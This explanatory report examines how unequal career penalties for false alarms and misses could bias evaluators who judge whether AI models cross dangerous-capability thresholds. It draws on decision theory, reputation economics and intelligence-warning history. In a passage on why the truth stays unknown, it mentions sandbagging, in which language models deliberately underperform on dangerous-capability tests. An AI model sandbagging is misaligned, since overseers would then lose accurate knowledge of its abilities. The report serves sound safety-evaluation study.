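# Career penalties for false alarms and misses among evaluators of dangerous AI capabilities

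## What capability evaluators decide and how they can be wrong

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities test whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could carry out a severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack, or seriously help someone else do so. Their work informs frontier safety policies, in which AI developers publish capability thresholds in advance and promise stronger safeguards or a pause once a model crosses one. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve developers with such policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

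Capability evaluators judge whether a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities. This judgement, the threshold call, can be wrong in two ways. Evaluators may declare a model over the threshold when it is under (a false alarm), or under when it is over (a miss). Either error can lead them to lose a job, influence inside the company, a contract, early access to the next model or their good name. This report calls any such loss a career penalty, whether it falls on a person or an organisation. If one error carries a much larger penalty than the other, evaluators may lean towards the error with the smaller penalty, perhaps without noticing. Whether they do, and in which direction, is an open question.

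### What a dangerous capability evaluation measures

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a capability as dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. An impressive skill doesn't necessarily do this, and whether it does depends on who is using the model. A state laboratory already has staff, money and materials, while a novice has almost none of these, so the same model may give one of them the last thing it needs to cause harm and leave the other far from able to. The evaluator therefore has to measure how much the model adds to what the actor could do with the tools it has anyway.

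*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of testing methods, distinguishes three kinds of test. Capability tests measure the most a model can do when someone pushes it. Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do by default, and control tests check whether safety measures hold when a model tries to get round them. A perfectly obedient model can fail a capability test badly, since it may obey the wrong person.

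Thresholds express this idea as conditions that a model either meets or does not. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. This help is judged against the tools available in 2021. The next level, "Critical", includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI reserves these levels for risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

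### From a test result to a safeguard

OpenAI's policy is a convenient example because it describes the process in detail and OpenAI (2026) still treats it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The case used here is a new model being assessed against the biology threshold.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with a model in November 2026, has one set of tests for High biological capability and another for Critical. Domain experts write the tests, which cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea through acquiring materials to release, and include practical matters such as troubleshooting a laboratory process. For the automated tests, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" beforehand, a score that it will take as a sign that the model may have reached the real threshold.

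Testers then try to bring out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation, to match what a determined attacker could get out of it. They use the strongest settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and work through many steps. OpenAI regards the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do in the world.

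Staff compile the scores, and anything that affects how to interpret them, in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert probing of the model or a laboratory study. OpenAI writes that the finding reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" as well as the indicative scores, so the group can take into account, for example, doubts about the soundness of the tests.

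If the group finds that a model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report then describes how the harm could occur, which safeguards protect against it, how well they work and what risk remains. The group may then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose others. OpenAI says the group will try to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may do so without the group's participation. The same leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms. A board committee oversees the process and can review decisions, and the board may reverse them.

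Other developers arrange the steps differently. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's subject experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold slightly below the real one. If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google analyses it more closely and prepares a response plan. If the analysts conclude that the model is still far from the real threshold, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. Google describes its internal reviews only in general terms and names no advisory group.

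Neither company claims its tests are conclusive. Google expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis", and Anthropic says it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but added a caveat about how confidently it could rule this out.

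Evaluators can rate two models from the same launch differently. OpenAI released two models on November 17, 2026, and rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement but GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). A rating can also interrupt work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company treated its then unreleased Astra model as over the Critical cyber threshold, as a precaution, because it could not rule out a crossing. This left a significant number of workloads idle until they met stricter security rules.

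### Who does the testing

Most of the people in this chain work for the developer. These internal evaluators build the tests, run them, write the reports and sit on the advisory groups.

Outside evaluators are more varied. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, tests models for biological misuse before release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later and its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. During that period, SecureBio reported that an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading screening when OpenAI had switched off the surrounding filters. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused them all. So an outside tester can change a product before release, though the eighteen days between access and the final report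 are a short time for finding out what a model cannot do.

Developers also hire contractors for work that requires scarce skills, such as specialist probing or laboratory studies. Some firms publish their own evaluations. For Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company's researchers write tests, run new models through them and post the results. Governments have their own institutes. The UK AI Security Institute measures the length of cyber tasks that a model can finish unaided. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the institute and the research organisation Apollo Research as outside testers of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend.

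An outside evaluator usually supplies evidence and opinion, while the developer makes the binding decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold. A contractor may never learn how much its findings affected that decision.

### False alarms and misses

Setting the call against the facts gives four outcomes.

| | The model is over the threshold | The model is under the threshold |
|---|---|---|
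| **Evaluators call it over** | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| **Evaluators call it under** | Miss | Correct all-clear |

OpenAI says that it wants tests with "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, so false alarms lower it. Recall is the share of real crossings that evaluators catch, so misses lower it. Suppose evaluators judge twenty models, of which five are over a threshold. They call six over, and four of those calls are right. Their precision is 4/6, or 67%, and their recall is 4/5, or 80%, with two false alarms and one miss. They could probably catch the fifth crossing by lowering their decision cut-off, the strength of evidence they need to call a model over, but they would then raise more false alarms. Moving the cut-off trades one error for the other, but better tests can improve both precision and recall.

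False alarms and misses are both errors in judging a model against the capability threshold, whether or not a disaster follows. Some awkward cases show why they have to be defined this way.

Suppose evaluators judge a model to be below the threshold when it could lead a novice through making a known pathogen, and the developer releases it without extra protection. That judgment is a miss even if, by luck, nobody ever tries to make the pathogen. OpenAI's threshold concerns what the model would enable, and the public is exposed to the risk for as long as the model is available.

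Now suppose that the evaluators raise the alarm over the same model. The developer adds safeguards, a would-be attacker gives up after the model refuses to help, and again no attack occurs. The alarm was correct and useful, but outsiders would struggle to distinguish it from a false one, because in both cases the developer spent money and delayed the launch, and no attack followed. Anyone who scored evaluators by whether disasters followed their warnings would penalize them for every warning that prevented one.

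A weak test can also give the right answer. Suppose an evaluator in a hurry tries a handful of prompts, the model fails, and the evaluator judges it to be under the threshold. If it really is under, the call is a correct all-clear, although the evaluator had almost no grounds for it. Careful work can still end in a miss if a capability stays hidden from every method known at the time. Getting the call right is therefore separate from doing the job well, and an employer who punishes one kind of failure will not always catch the other.

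The definitions are harder to apply to borderline cases, because it is unclear how much help is "meaningful" and how much training makes someone more than a novice. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also reports a trial in which 153 participants did laboratory work, and AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on completing a multistage procedure. OpenAI's wording is about creating a threat, which gives more weight to the laboratory result. But the trial could be too small to detect a modest effect, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the two findings together show meaningful help.

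### Why the truth often stays unknown

To compute precision or recall, someone has to know which models were really over the threshold. Often nobody does.

Much of the difficulty is that a model that completes a task has the ability, but a model that fails may either lack it or have it without the tester having found how to bring it out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example from cybersecurity in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common class of memory flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several. An evaluator who had stopped at 5% would have badly underestimated the model. Barnett and Thiergart allow that newer models may depend less on such aids, which would shrink these gaps, but they know of no principled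 way to tell when elicitation has reached the limit.

Tests also only approximate real conditions. Nobody can safely let a model attack a working power grid or ask volunteers to grow a dangerous virus, so testers use practice networks and harmless substitutes. CSIS argues that evaluators should publish these limits with their scores. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Grey and Segerie cite research in which experimenters got language models to score poorly on dangerous capability tests while maintaining their scores on general ones.

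Later events provide limited evidence of whether an evaluator was right. After an alarm, safeguards prevent the misuse that would have confirmed it. After an all-clear, attacks on the scale OpenAI has in mind are so rare that years without one provide little evidence about any single model, which the developer will probably have replaced by then. If an attacker did use AI, there might be no trace of it.

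A miss is easier to expose than a false alarm. One convincing demonstration of a dangerous ability can prove a miss, but proving a false alarm requires showing that the model lacked the ability, which tests do badly. Even a demonstration may not prove a miss, because it may rely on tools that appeared after the evaluator made the call. OpenAI aims its tests at what the attacker in its scenario could extract with the best scaffolds available at the time. By that standard, an evaluator who judged in March that a model could not hack well could have been right, even if someone got it to do so in September using newer scaffolds.

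Employers, clients and the public therefore usually react to what they believe about a call and to the losses it visibly caused, rather than to a known error.

### The argument from unequal penalties

The worry about career penalties has four premises.

1. Evaluators have discretion in threshold calls.
2. False alarms cost them more than misses do.
3. Such costs move even honest judgements.
4. Existing rules and checks do not correct the effect.

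If all four hold, evaluators call crossings less often than the evidence justifies, given how much each kind of error harms the public. This assumes that false alarms don't harm the public more than misses do. If they did, some reluctance to raise the alarm would be appropriate.

Evaluators use their judgment well before they reach a final decision. They choose which tests to build, how many days to spend on elicitation, whether a failed run reflects the model or a broken tool, and whether a borderline score needs closer study. These choices could bias the results without anyone falsifying them, for example if a tester looks harder for flaws in an alarming score than in a reassuring one.

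The predicted direction of error depends on which mistake does more harm to an evaluator's career. If a miss did more harm, because a public failure would end a career while an unneeded precaution would draw no comment, the same reasoning would predict too many alarms. If the penalties differed between employers, evaluators might not err in a common direction.

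## How unequal penalties change the evidence an evaluator demands

An honest evaluator still has to decide how much evidence is enough to raise an alarm, and the best answer depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Signal detection theory offers a way to work this out. Psychologists use it to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, but it applies to any yes-or-no decision based on noisy evidence.

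The test scores of models above and below a danger threshold overlap, so some models under it will get alarming results and some over it will get reassuring ones. CREATE (2022), a homeland security research centre, describes the same problem in airport screening. However accurate an algorithm is, the scores of dangerous and harmless passengers overlap, so someone has to choose the score above which staff treat a passenger as dangerous. *Better Decisions through Science*, by Swets, Dawes and Monahan, treats the choice of that cut-off as separate from the accuracy of the test. Career penalties mainly affect where evaluators set the cut-off.

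### The best cut-off

Suppose that evaluators boil down all their evidence about a model to one score. Among models under the threshold, scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Among models over it, the curve has the same width but a mean of d. The larger d is, the better the test tells the two groups apart. Let p be the probability that a model is over the threshold before anyone has seen its score. The cut-off with the lowest expected cost is then

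cut-off = d/2 + ln(b)/d

where ln is the natural logarithm and

b = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

The formula comes from comparing two expected losses. The expected loss from calling a model over the threshold is the probability that it is under, times the penalty for a false alarm. The expected loss from calling it under is the probability that it is over, times the penalty for a miss. A score of x multiplies the odds of a crossing by e^(dx − d²/2), so a higher score raises the expected loss from calling the model under and lowers the expected loss from calling it over. The cut-off is the score at which the two losses are equal. It lies halfway between the curves when b is 1, moves up when crossings are rare or the penalty for a false alarm is large, and moves down when the penalty for a miss is large.

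Put more simply, the rule is that an evaluator should raise the alarm when the probability of a crossing exceeds the penalty for a false alarm divided by the sum of the penalties for a false alarm and a miss. Doctors follow similar rules, and their threshold for acting can be very low. According to the National Academies' *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology*, many physicians would treat a patient for a blood clot in the lung at a 5 to 10% chance of a clot if an allergy ruled out the definitive test. A doctor who treats at 5% is acting as though leaving a real clot untreated were 19 times as bad as treating someone who has none.

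### A worked example

All the inputs here are assumptions. Of 100 models, 20 are over the threshold. The test has a d of 2. A false alarm does society 1 unit of harm and a miss does 20.

With these inputs b is 4 × 1/20, or 0.2, and the best cut-off is about 0.2. Evaluators who use it miss 4% of crossings and flag 42% of the safe models, which is about 34 false alarms. The total social cost is about 48 units, and no other cut-off on this test gives a lower total when misses are weighted so heavily.

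Now suppose the evaluator's penalty for a false alarm is 4 times the penalty for a miss. If the evaluator considers only these penalties, b is 4 × 4, or 16, and the best cut-off rises to about 2.4. The evaluator then misses 65% of crossings and flags 1% of safe models, and the social cost rises to about 261 units. The table adds two other sets of penalties.

| Penalty to the evaluator | Probability of a crossing needed for an alarm | Cut-off | Crossings missed | Safe models flagged | Social cost |
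|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 100 times a false alarm | 1% | −0.6 | 0.5% | 73% | 60 |
| A miss costs 20 times a false alarm | 5% | 0.2 | 4% | 42% | 48 |
| Both errors cost the same | 50% | 1.7 | 38% | 5% | 155 |
| A false alarm costs 4 times a miss | 80% | 2.4 | 65% | 1% | 261 |

Equal penalties are far from ideal because society loses much more from a miss than from a false alarm. An evaluator who loses the same amount from either error still misses 38% of crossings. Penalties work best when they have the same ratio as the harms the two errors do to society. An evaluator who fears misses five times too much also does some harm, by causing needless safeguards and delays, but on these assumptions it is much less than the harm from equal penalties. That comparison could change if false alarms did more damage than assumed in the example.

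Treating all 100 models as over the threshold, without testing any, would result in a loss of 80 units. So in this example, society would do better with no evaluator than with one who faces the 4-to-1 penalty, as long as leaders take the calls at face value. Leaders who knew about the penalty could correct for it. After an all-clear from this evaluator, the model still has a 14% chance of being over the threshold, compared with 1.5% after an all-clear at the best cut-off. Safeguards are worth having above about 5%, so leaders should add them despite the all-clear. But to make this correction, they would need to know where the evaluator's cut-off was, which even the evaluator may not know.

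The damage also depends on the quality of the test, because the penalties influence the evaluator's decision more when the evidence is weak. With a d of 3, the 4-to-1 penalty raises the social cost from 22 units to 114. With a d of 1, it raises the cost from 76 to 395, and the evaluator misses 99% of crossings.

Experiments on perception support the prediction that payoffs shift cut-offs. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* describes how a monkey judging an ambiguous stimulus shifts its cut-off when one answer earns a larger reward, so that it chooses that answer on more trials. A monkey working for a reward is very different from a professional protecting a career, and studies of auditors and inspectors offer closer evidence.

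### The chance, severity and delay of a penalty

A 4-to-1 penalty against false alarms may seem odd, since a miss that led to a disaster would surely hurt an evaluator more than a needless delay. It can arise because people give less weight to losses that are unlikely or far off. The expected penalty for an error is roughly

chance of being found wrong × severity × discount for delay.

Suppose an exposed miss would be ten times as bad for an evaluator as an exposed false alarm. Colleagues quickly recognize 60% of false alarms as wrong, but only 2% of misses come to light, and this takes years. Because she may have changed jobs by then, she gives the penalty for a miss 75% of the weight it would have today. If the penalty for an exposed false alarm is 1, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 1 × 1 = 0.6 for a false alarm and 0.02 × 10 × 0.75 = 0.15 for a miss, so the false alarm has four times the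 expected penalty.

A false alarm can attract blame quickly because its effects appear at once. The launch slips, or computers sit idle, as they did after OpenAI's precautionary call in August 2026. A rival may release a similar model with no obvious harm. This may convince colleagues that the alarm was false, though it doesn't prove it. After a miss, the model launches on time, and any harm comes later, when somebody misuses it. The evaluator is blamed only if investigators trace the misuse back to the model.

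Colleagues who can't tell false alarms from correct ones will punish some correct ones too. Suppose a correct alarm brings a quarter of the penalty for a false alarm, or 0.15 in the example. The evaluator then loses as much by warning correctly as by missing the crossing. If she considered only her career, no score would be high enough to justify an alarm.

Timing can also push evaluators towards raising alarms. Once a model is public, thousands of people can try to get something dangerous out of it, and one may succeed within days, while people still remember who cleared it. A false alarm may pass unnoticed if the extra safeguards are cheap and customers barely notice them. An evaluator who said only that she couldn't rule out a crossing is also hard to prove wrong. Under these conditions a miss is the greater risk to a career, and the formula predicts that evaluators will raise too many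 alarms.

How errors come to light affects how hard evaluators work as well as where they set the cut-off. In the lecture slides *Reputation in Markets*, Wolitzky (2024) explains a model by the economists Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn in which a firm's reputation is the market's belief about its current quality. If only breakdowns reveal quality, firms with good reputations keep investing because they have the most to lose, while firms with bad reputations neglect quality. If only breakthroughs reveal it, firms with good reputations neglect quality and the others work hard to prove themselves. If nothing that customers see depends on quality, no firm invests. Evaluators are close to this last case if their misses never surface and nobody recognises their correct alarms, and they would then have little reputational reason to build better tests.

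### Three models of reputation

The examples so far took the size of the penalty as given. Economists have also modelled how such penalties arise when employers or clients judge an adviser by the advice they receive.

Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) models managers who copy each other. Two managers decide in turn whether to make the same investment. Each is either skilled or unskilled, and neither the managers nor their employers know which. Skilled managers receive useful information, and if both are skilled they receive the same information. Unskilled managers receive noise. The employers see both decisions and how the investment turns out, then revise their opinion of each manager.

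The second manager to decide does best by copying the first, even when her own information points the other way. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) explains that if both prove wrong, employers can blame bad luck that misled two skilled people. A manager who goes her own way and is wrong has no such excuse.

Some made-up numbers show how strong the pull can be for evaluators. Half of them are skilled. Skilled evaluators get evidence that points the right way 80% of the time, while the others might as well toss a coin. Half of the models are over the threshold. An employer who assumes that the second evaluator reports honestly would put the chance that she is skilled at these levels:

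| | The first evaluator was right | The first evaluator was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The second agrees** | 65% | 46% |
| **The second disagrees** | 13% | 53% |

If a second evaluator's evidence contradicts the first evaluator's call, each of them is equally likely to be right. Disagreeing would gain her about 7 points if the first evaluator was wrong and lose her more than 50 if the first was right, so agreeing is safer for her reputation.

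In Scharfstein and Stein's model, employers eventually learn the truth, but the employers of capability evaluators often do not. An employer who never learned it could judge the second evaluator's skill only by whether she agreed with the first. With the same numbers, the employer would give her a 60% chance of being skilled if she agreed and 33% if she disagreed.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that herding can happen even if skilled people don't share information. An adviser who wants to look accurate gives the answer that is more likely to prove right. Suppose only 20% of models are over the threshold and evaluators' evidence is right 65% of the time on average, as in the numbers above. An alarming result then raises the chance that a model is over the threshold to only 32%. An evaluator who wanted to look accurate would still say the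 model is under the threshold, even with no earlier call to copy. Yet 32% is far above the 5% chance that justified an alarm in the worked example.

Later evaluators may copy an alarm as readily as an all-clear. Evidence of copying among investors is modest. Bikhchandani and Sharma report two studies of American pension and mutual funds. For every 100 funds trading a typical stock, about 2.5 more traded in the same direction than would be expected if they had decided independently. The studies could not isolate the effect of reputation.

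Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considered an adviser who fears looking biased. She has imperfect information about which of two states is true and advises the same decision maker twice. A good adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a bad one always pushes for the same decision. The decision maker doesn't know which kind he has, but after each round he learns the true state and revises his opinion of her.

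Morris works backwards from the second round, when advisers no longer have a reason to protect their reputations. Good advisers then tell the truth, and bad ones push their cause. The decision maker pays more attention to an adviser he trusts, so a good adviser wants to finish the first round with a good reputation. But bad advisers give the suspicious advice more often than good ones do in that round, so giving it harms an adviser's reputation even if it turns out to be right.

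This could happen to an evaluator whose managers suspect her of wanting to slow AI down whatever the evidence. Suppose they think she is 90% likely to be unbiased, that her information is right three times in four, and that a biased evaluator would always raise the alarm. If they assume unbiased evaluators are honest, an alarm that proves right lowers their confidence that she is unbiased to 87%, and one that proves wrong lowers it to 69%. An all-clear raises it to 100%, even if the all-clear proves wrong. If she cares enough about her influence over later calls, she may give an all-clear she doesn't believe, and managers who understand her position then learn nothing from it.

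The direction of the error depends on which bias people suspect. If the public thinks that an outside evaluator protects the companies that pay it, an all-clear looks suspicious, and even an unbiased evaluator may raise too many alarms. Chen and Ishida identify conditions in which experts gain by giving the politically incorrect advice, so a blunt warning isn't proof of honesty either. If listeners suspect bias in both directions, Morris finds that good advisers can tell the truth when there are only two messages. With more messages, advice would cluster in the middle, which for an evaluator might mean saying that a crossing is possible but unproven.

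*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) showed that concern for reputation can wipe out all the gains from expert advice. In its model, the expert is a mechanic, and each car is equally likely to need a new engine or a tune-up. Only the mechanic can tell which. Customers can see which repairs he made to earlier cars but not whether they were the right ones. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one replaces every engine.

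Each engine he replaces makes the mechanic look worse, and after enough in a row nobody will hire him. Just before he reaches that point, a good mechanic will give a car a tune-up even if it needs an engine, because this proves he isn't the bad type. Customers expect this and stop hiring him one engine earlier. He then has the same reason to avoid the engine before that, and so on back to the first car. The more he cares about future business, the closer his gains fall to zero.

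An evaluator on contract can lose a client's trust by raising alarms, even correct ones. Suppose a client thinks there is a 1% chance that an evaluator flags every model. An honest evaluator who is always right flags one model in five, so each alarm multiplies the odds that the evaluator flags everything by five. Three correct alarms in a row raise the client's estimate from 1% to 56%. An evaluator who has already raised two alarms therefore has a reason to call the third model safe, even if it is dangerous.

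Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, found that the problem remains if customers also get imperfect information about how the repairs turned out. But the problem depends on customers being free to refuse the service, so an evaluator whose tests were required by law would be less exposed to it. The original model also assumes that each customer visits only once, and Ely and Välimäki found that people can avoid the losses when everyone involved has long-run objectives. An AI developer that uses the same evaluators year after year might benefit from keeping an honest one through a run of alarms.

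### How a call can shift without a lie

These pressures can influence the small choices evaluators make before deciding whether a capability is dangerous, and each choice can change how much evidence it takes to raise an alarm.

Evaluators choose how much effort to put into elicitation. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model testing as a search for the most dangerous thing an AI system can do. The estimate is the highest level of danger that any test detects, so in their model it can be too low but never too high. The chance of missing that a system has crossed a danger threshold grows exponentially as the tests become less sensitive. For example, if a set of tests has an 86% chance of detecting a crossing, halving its sensitivity reduces that chance to 63%. A team could halve sensitivity by spending less time on prompts and tools,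 and still report every score accurately.

Stopping as soon as the model fails has a similar effect. Written tasks and laboratory trials can also lead to different conclusions, as in the studies that CSIS reports, so an evaluator may determine the conclusion by choosing which kind of test to run.

Retesting is a subtler case, because checking a surprising result is good practice, but choosing which results to recheck changes the error rates. Suppose a test catches 80% of real crossings and wrongly flags 10% of safe models, and repeat runs are independent. If evaluators rerun only the alarming results and raise the alarm only if both runs agree, they catch 64% of crossings and flag 1% of safe models. If they rerun only the reassuring results and count an alarm on either run, they catch 96% of crossings and flag 19% of safe models.

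The wording of a result can affect the decision after testing is over. An evaluator may report the same score as "the evidence does not establish a crossing" or "we cannot rule out a crossing." Leaders will probably carry on with the launch if they read the first sentence and ask for more tests if they read the second.

An evaluator who fears a miss can make all these choices the other way, by testing for longer, rerunning failed attempts and choosing the more worrying wording. In either direction, evaluators may have a sensible reason for each choice and still end up with a cut-off they would not have chosen openly.

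### Whether professional norms outweigh the penalties

Evaluators may care more about doing the job well, or about preventing a catastrophe, than about their careers. Suppose that the evaluator in the worked example still faces the 4-to-1 penalty but also minds one unit of social cost as much as she minds the career penalty for a miss. Her total penalty is now 5 for a false alarm (4 + 1) and 21 for a miss (1 + 20). Her cut-off falls from 2.4 to just under 1, she misses 15% of crossings instead of 65%, and the social cost falls from 261 units to 74. A moderate concern for the public therefore removes most of the harm caused by the career penalties, at least when misses are as harmful as the example assumes.

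Dedication helps less if the pressure comes through reputation. Morris's good adviser has no selfish motive. She hides what she knows because she wants to be believed on later decisions, a worry intelligence officers know as the fear of crying wolf. A dedicated evaluator could reason the same way and save her credibility for a more dangerous model next year. A norm against lying also may not help much with decisions that don't feel like lying, such as when to stop testing.

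Still, Morris's analysis identifies conditions that favour honesty. Advisers who value telling the truth for its own sake are more likely to do so than advisers who care only about the resulting decisions. If an adviser can later prove what she saw, concern for her reputation can keep her honest. Saved scores and transcripts might therefore protect an evaluator better than an expert impression that nobody can check. Concern for reputation is certain to silence a good adviser only if the present decision matters little compared with future ones. So an evaluator who believes a model could help kill thousands of people has much more reason to speak up than one with a borderline score.

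In the mechanic's case, trust can survive if enough mechanics always do the right repair, whatever it does to their reputation. If a wrong repair hurts a customer three times as much as a right one helps, the formula in Wolitzky's slides implies that customers will keep hiring mechanics as long as they think more than half always do the right repair. A few such mechanics make little difference, because the ordinary good ones still need to show that they aren't bad. Professional norms could protect evaluators in the same way, but only if clients believe that most evaluators follow them.

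## What intelligence agencies learned about warning

Intelligence analysts have long had to decide how much evidence justifies an alarm, and they are blamed for both false alarms and misses. Strategic warning is the closest match to a threshold call. *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002) defines it as telling policy officials about an important change in a threat early and convincingly enough for them to reconsider how well prepared the country is. Tactical warning comes much later. Grabo (1987), who spent 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, explains in *Warning Intelligence* that by then an attack has begun or nobody can call it back, and leaders have almost no time to plan a response.

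### Too early to convince, too late to help

Analysts who wait for proof may warn too late, but without proof they may convince nobody. Davis writes that analysts take the blame for failing to warn if they are too cautious and face criticism for "crying wolf" if they are too aggressive. The evidence usually improves as the danger gets closer, but there is less time to use it. If an army needs two weeks to move its troops, a warning three weeks ahead that an attack is 30% likely is more useful than a near-certain warning the evening before.

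Leaders have reasons to resist a warning. Davis points out that they have limited forces, money and attention, so preparing for a threat that never arrives can mean neglecting a real one. They also dislike costly and unpopular precautions. Yet he reports a senior official's view that most potentially devastating threats look unlikely at first, so analysts have to work out which unlikely threats deserve serious attention.

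Intelligence agencies learn mostly from their failures because successful warnings are hard to identify. Grabo notes that it is rarely possible to prove that a forecast averted a disaster, and Davis found that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics kept a scorecard of warnings that worked.

Chan (1979) warns in *The Intelligence of Stupidity* that such retrospective case studies contain important biases. One of Grabo's own generalisations shows how this can happen. She writes that every warning failure probably had someone who was right but never got a proper hearing, and that the minority was right more often than not. But when a warning fails, the majority was wrong by definition, so dissenters will usually look wise. To judge whether dissenters deserve more weight, one would also have to count the times they raised an alarm and nothing happened.

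Chan also argues that accuracy alone is a poor measure of a warning, because a warning's value depends on the policy decisions it serves. Davis describes a similar proposal from a 1996 working group on intelligence reform, which wanted to judge warning by whether the country was adequately prepared, even if the particular attack came as a surprise. An analyst could then do well by warning of a general danger without predicting the date.

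Analysts can miss warnings for reasons other than fear of blame. In the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, CIA analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon. According to Davis, they assumed Iraq needed several years to recover from its war with Iran, and so many of them shared this assumption that they rarely examined it. Grabo adds that analysts hate to change a view they have already put in print. She also thinks people with rigorous academic training can find it especially hard to make a judgement from evidence they know is inadequate. An evaluator with a research background could hesitate for the same reason, even if nobody would punish a false alarm.

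After the Kuwait failure, the CIA taught its analysts to state the assumptions behind a forecast and the early signs that would show those assumptions were wrong. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that the profession adopted many such practices untested, because respected insiders endorsed them, and that some may make analysis worse.

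### How false alarms weaken later warnings

Grabo considers the timing of an attack one of the hardest things to predict. Troops may be in position long before their supplies arrive. Bad weather may delay an operation, or commanders may change the date because they think the enemy has discovered their plans. Political leaders may still hope to get what they want by negotiating. Better intelligence can make this worse, because the sooner analysts spot the preparations, the longer everyone waits while nothing happens. As more warnings seem false, leaders become more likely to ignore a correct one.

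Her main example is the German attack on Western Europe in 1940. Hitler postponed it repeatedly, often at the last minute. A senior officer in German military intelligence passed some of the warnings to the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. His warnings were correct when he gave them, but each postponement made them look false. When Germany finally attacked on May 10, neither the French nor the Dutch had alerted their forces.

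Leaders can reasonably trust a source less after several apparent false alarms, but they can go too far. Suppose a leader thinks there is an even chance that a source is good. The enemy often changes its plans, so an attack follows only half of a good source's warnings, compared with 5% of a useless source's. After three warnings and no attack, the chance that the source is good falls to 13%, but the chance that an attack will follow the next warning is still 11%, down from 28% at the start. If the country would fall with its army unprepared, 11% is ample reason to put the army on alert.

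Grabo concludes that analysts can't hold back a warning because the enemy might delay, and that leaders should not relax when a predicted date passes.

### The two alerts of 1973

Israel had a false alarm and a disastrous miss within six months. In the spring of 1973, Egypt prepared for war along the Suez Canal, and its president, Anwar Sadat, talked openly of fighting. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, thought an attack was unlikely. His analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The chief of staff, David Elazar, was less confident. Israel called up some reservists and sped up its military preparations at a cost of millions of dollars, but no attack came.

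Zeira seemed to have been right, but accounts differ on whether Sadat was bluffing or had put off a real attack, and Israel's preparations may have helped persuade him to wait. It is hard to show that the alarm was false, as it is with a threshold call.

In the autumn Egypt and Syria massed their forces again. Egypt described its deployment as an exercise, one of the simple tricks Grabo says can put an enemy off guard. On October 1 a junior Israeli intelligence officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote that the exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass the report up. Military intelligence continued to rate war as unlikely. In the early hours of October 6, a well-placed Egyptian source, who had also warned of an attack in the spring, warned that war would start that day. Israel began a large mobilisation that morning, and the attack came at two in the afternoon, about four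 hours earlier than Israeli commanders expected. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

The following April, a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, president of Israel's Supreme Court, recommended that Zeira and Elazar be removed from their posts, and both left. Elazar lost his job over the miss even though he had supported the earlier alert.

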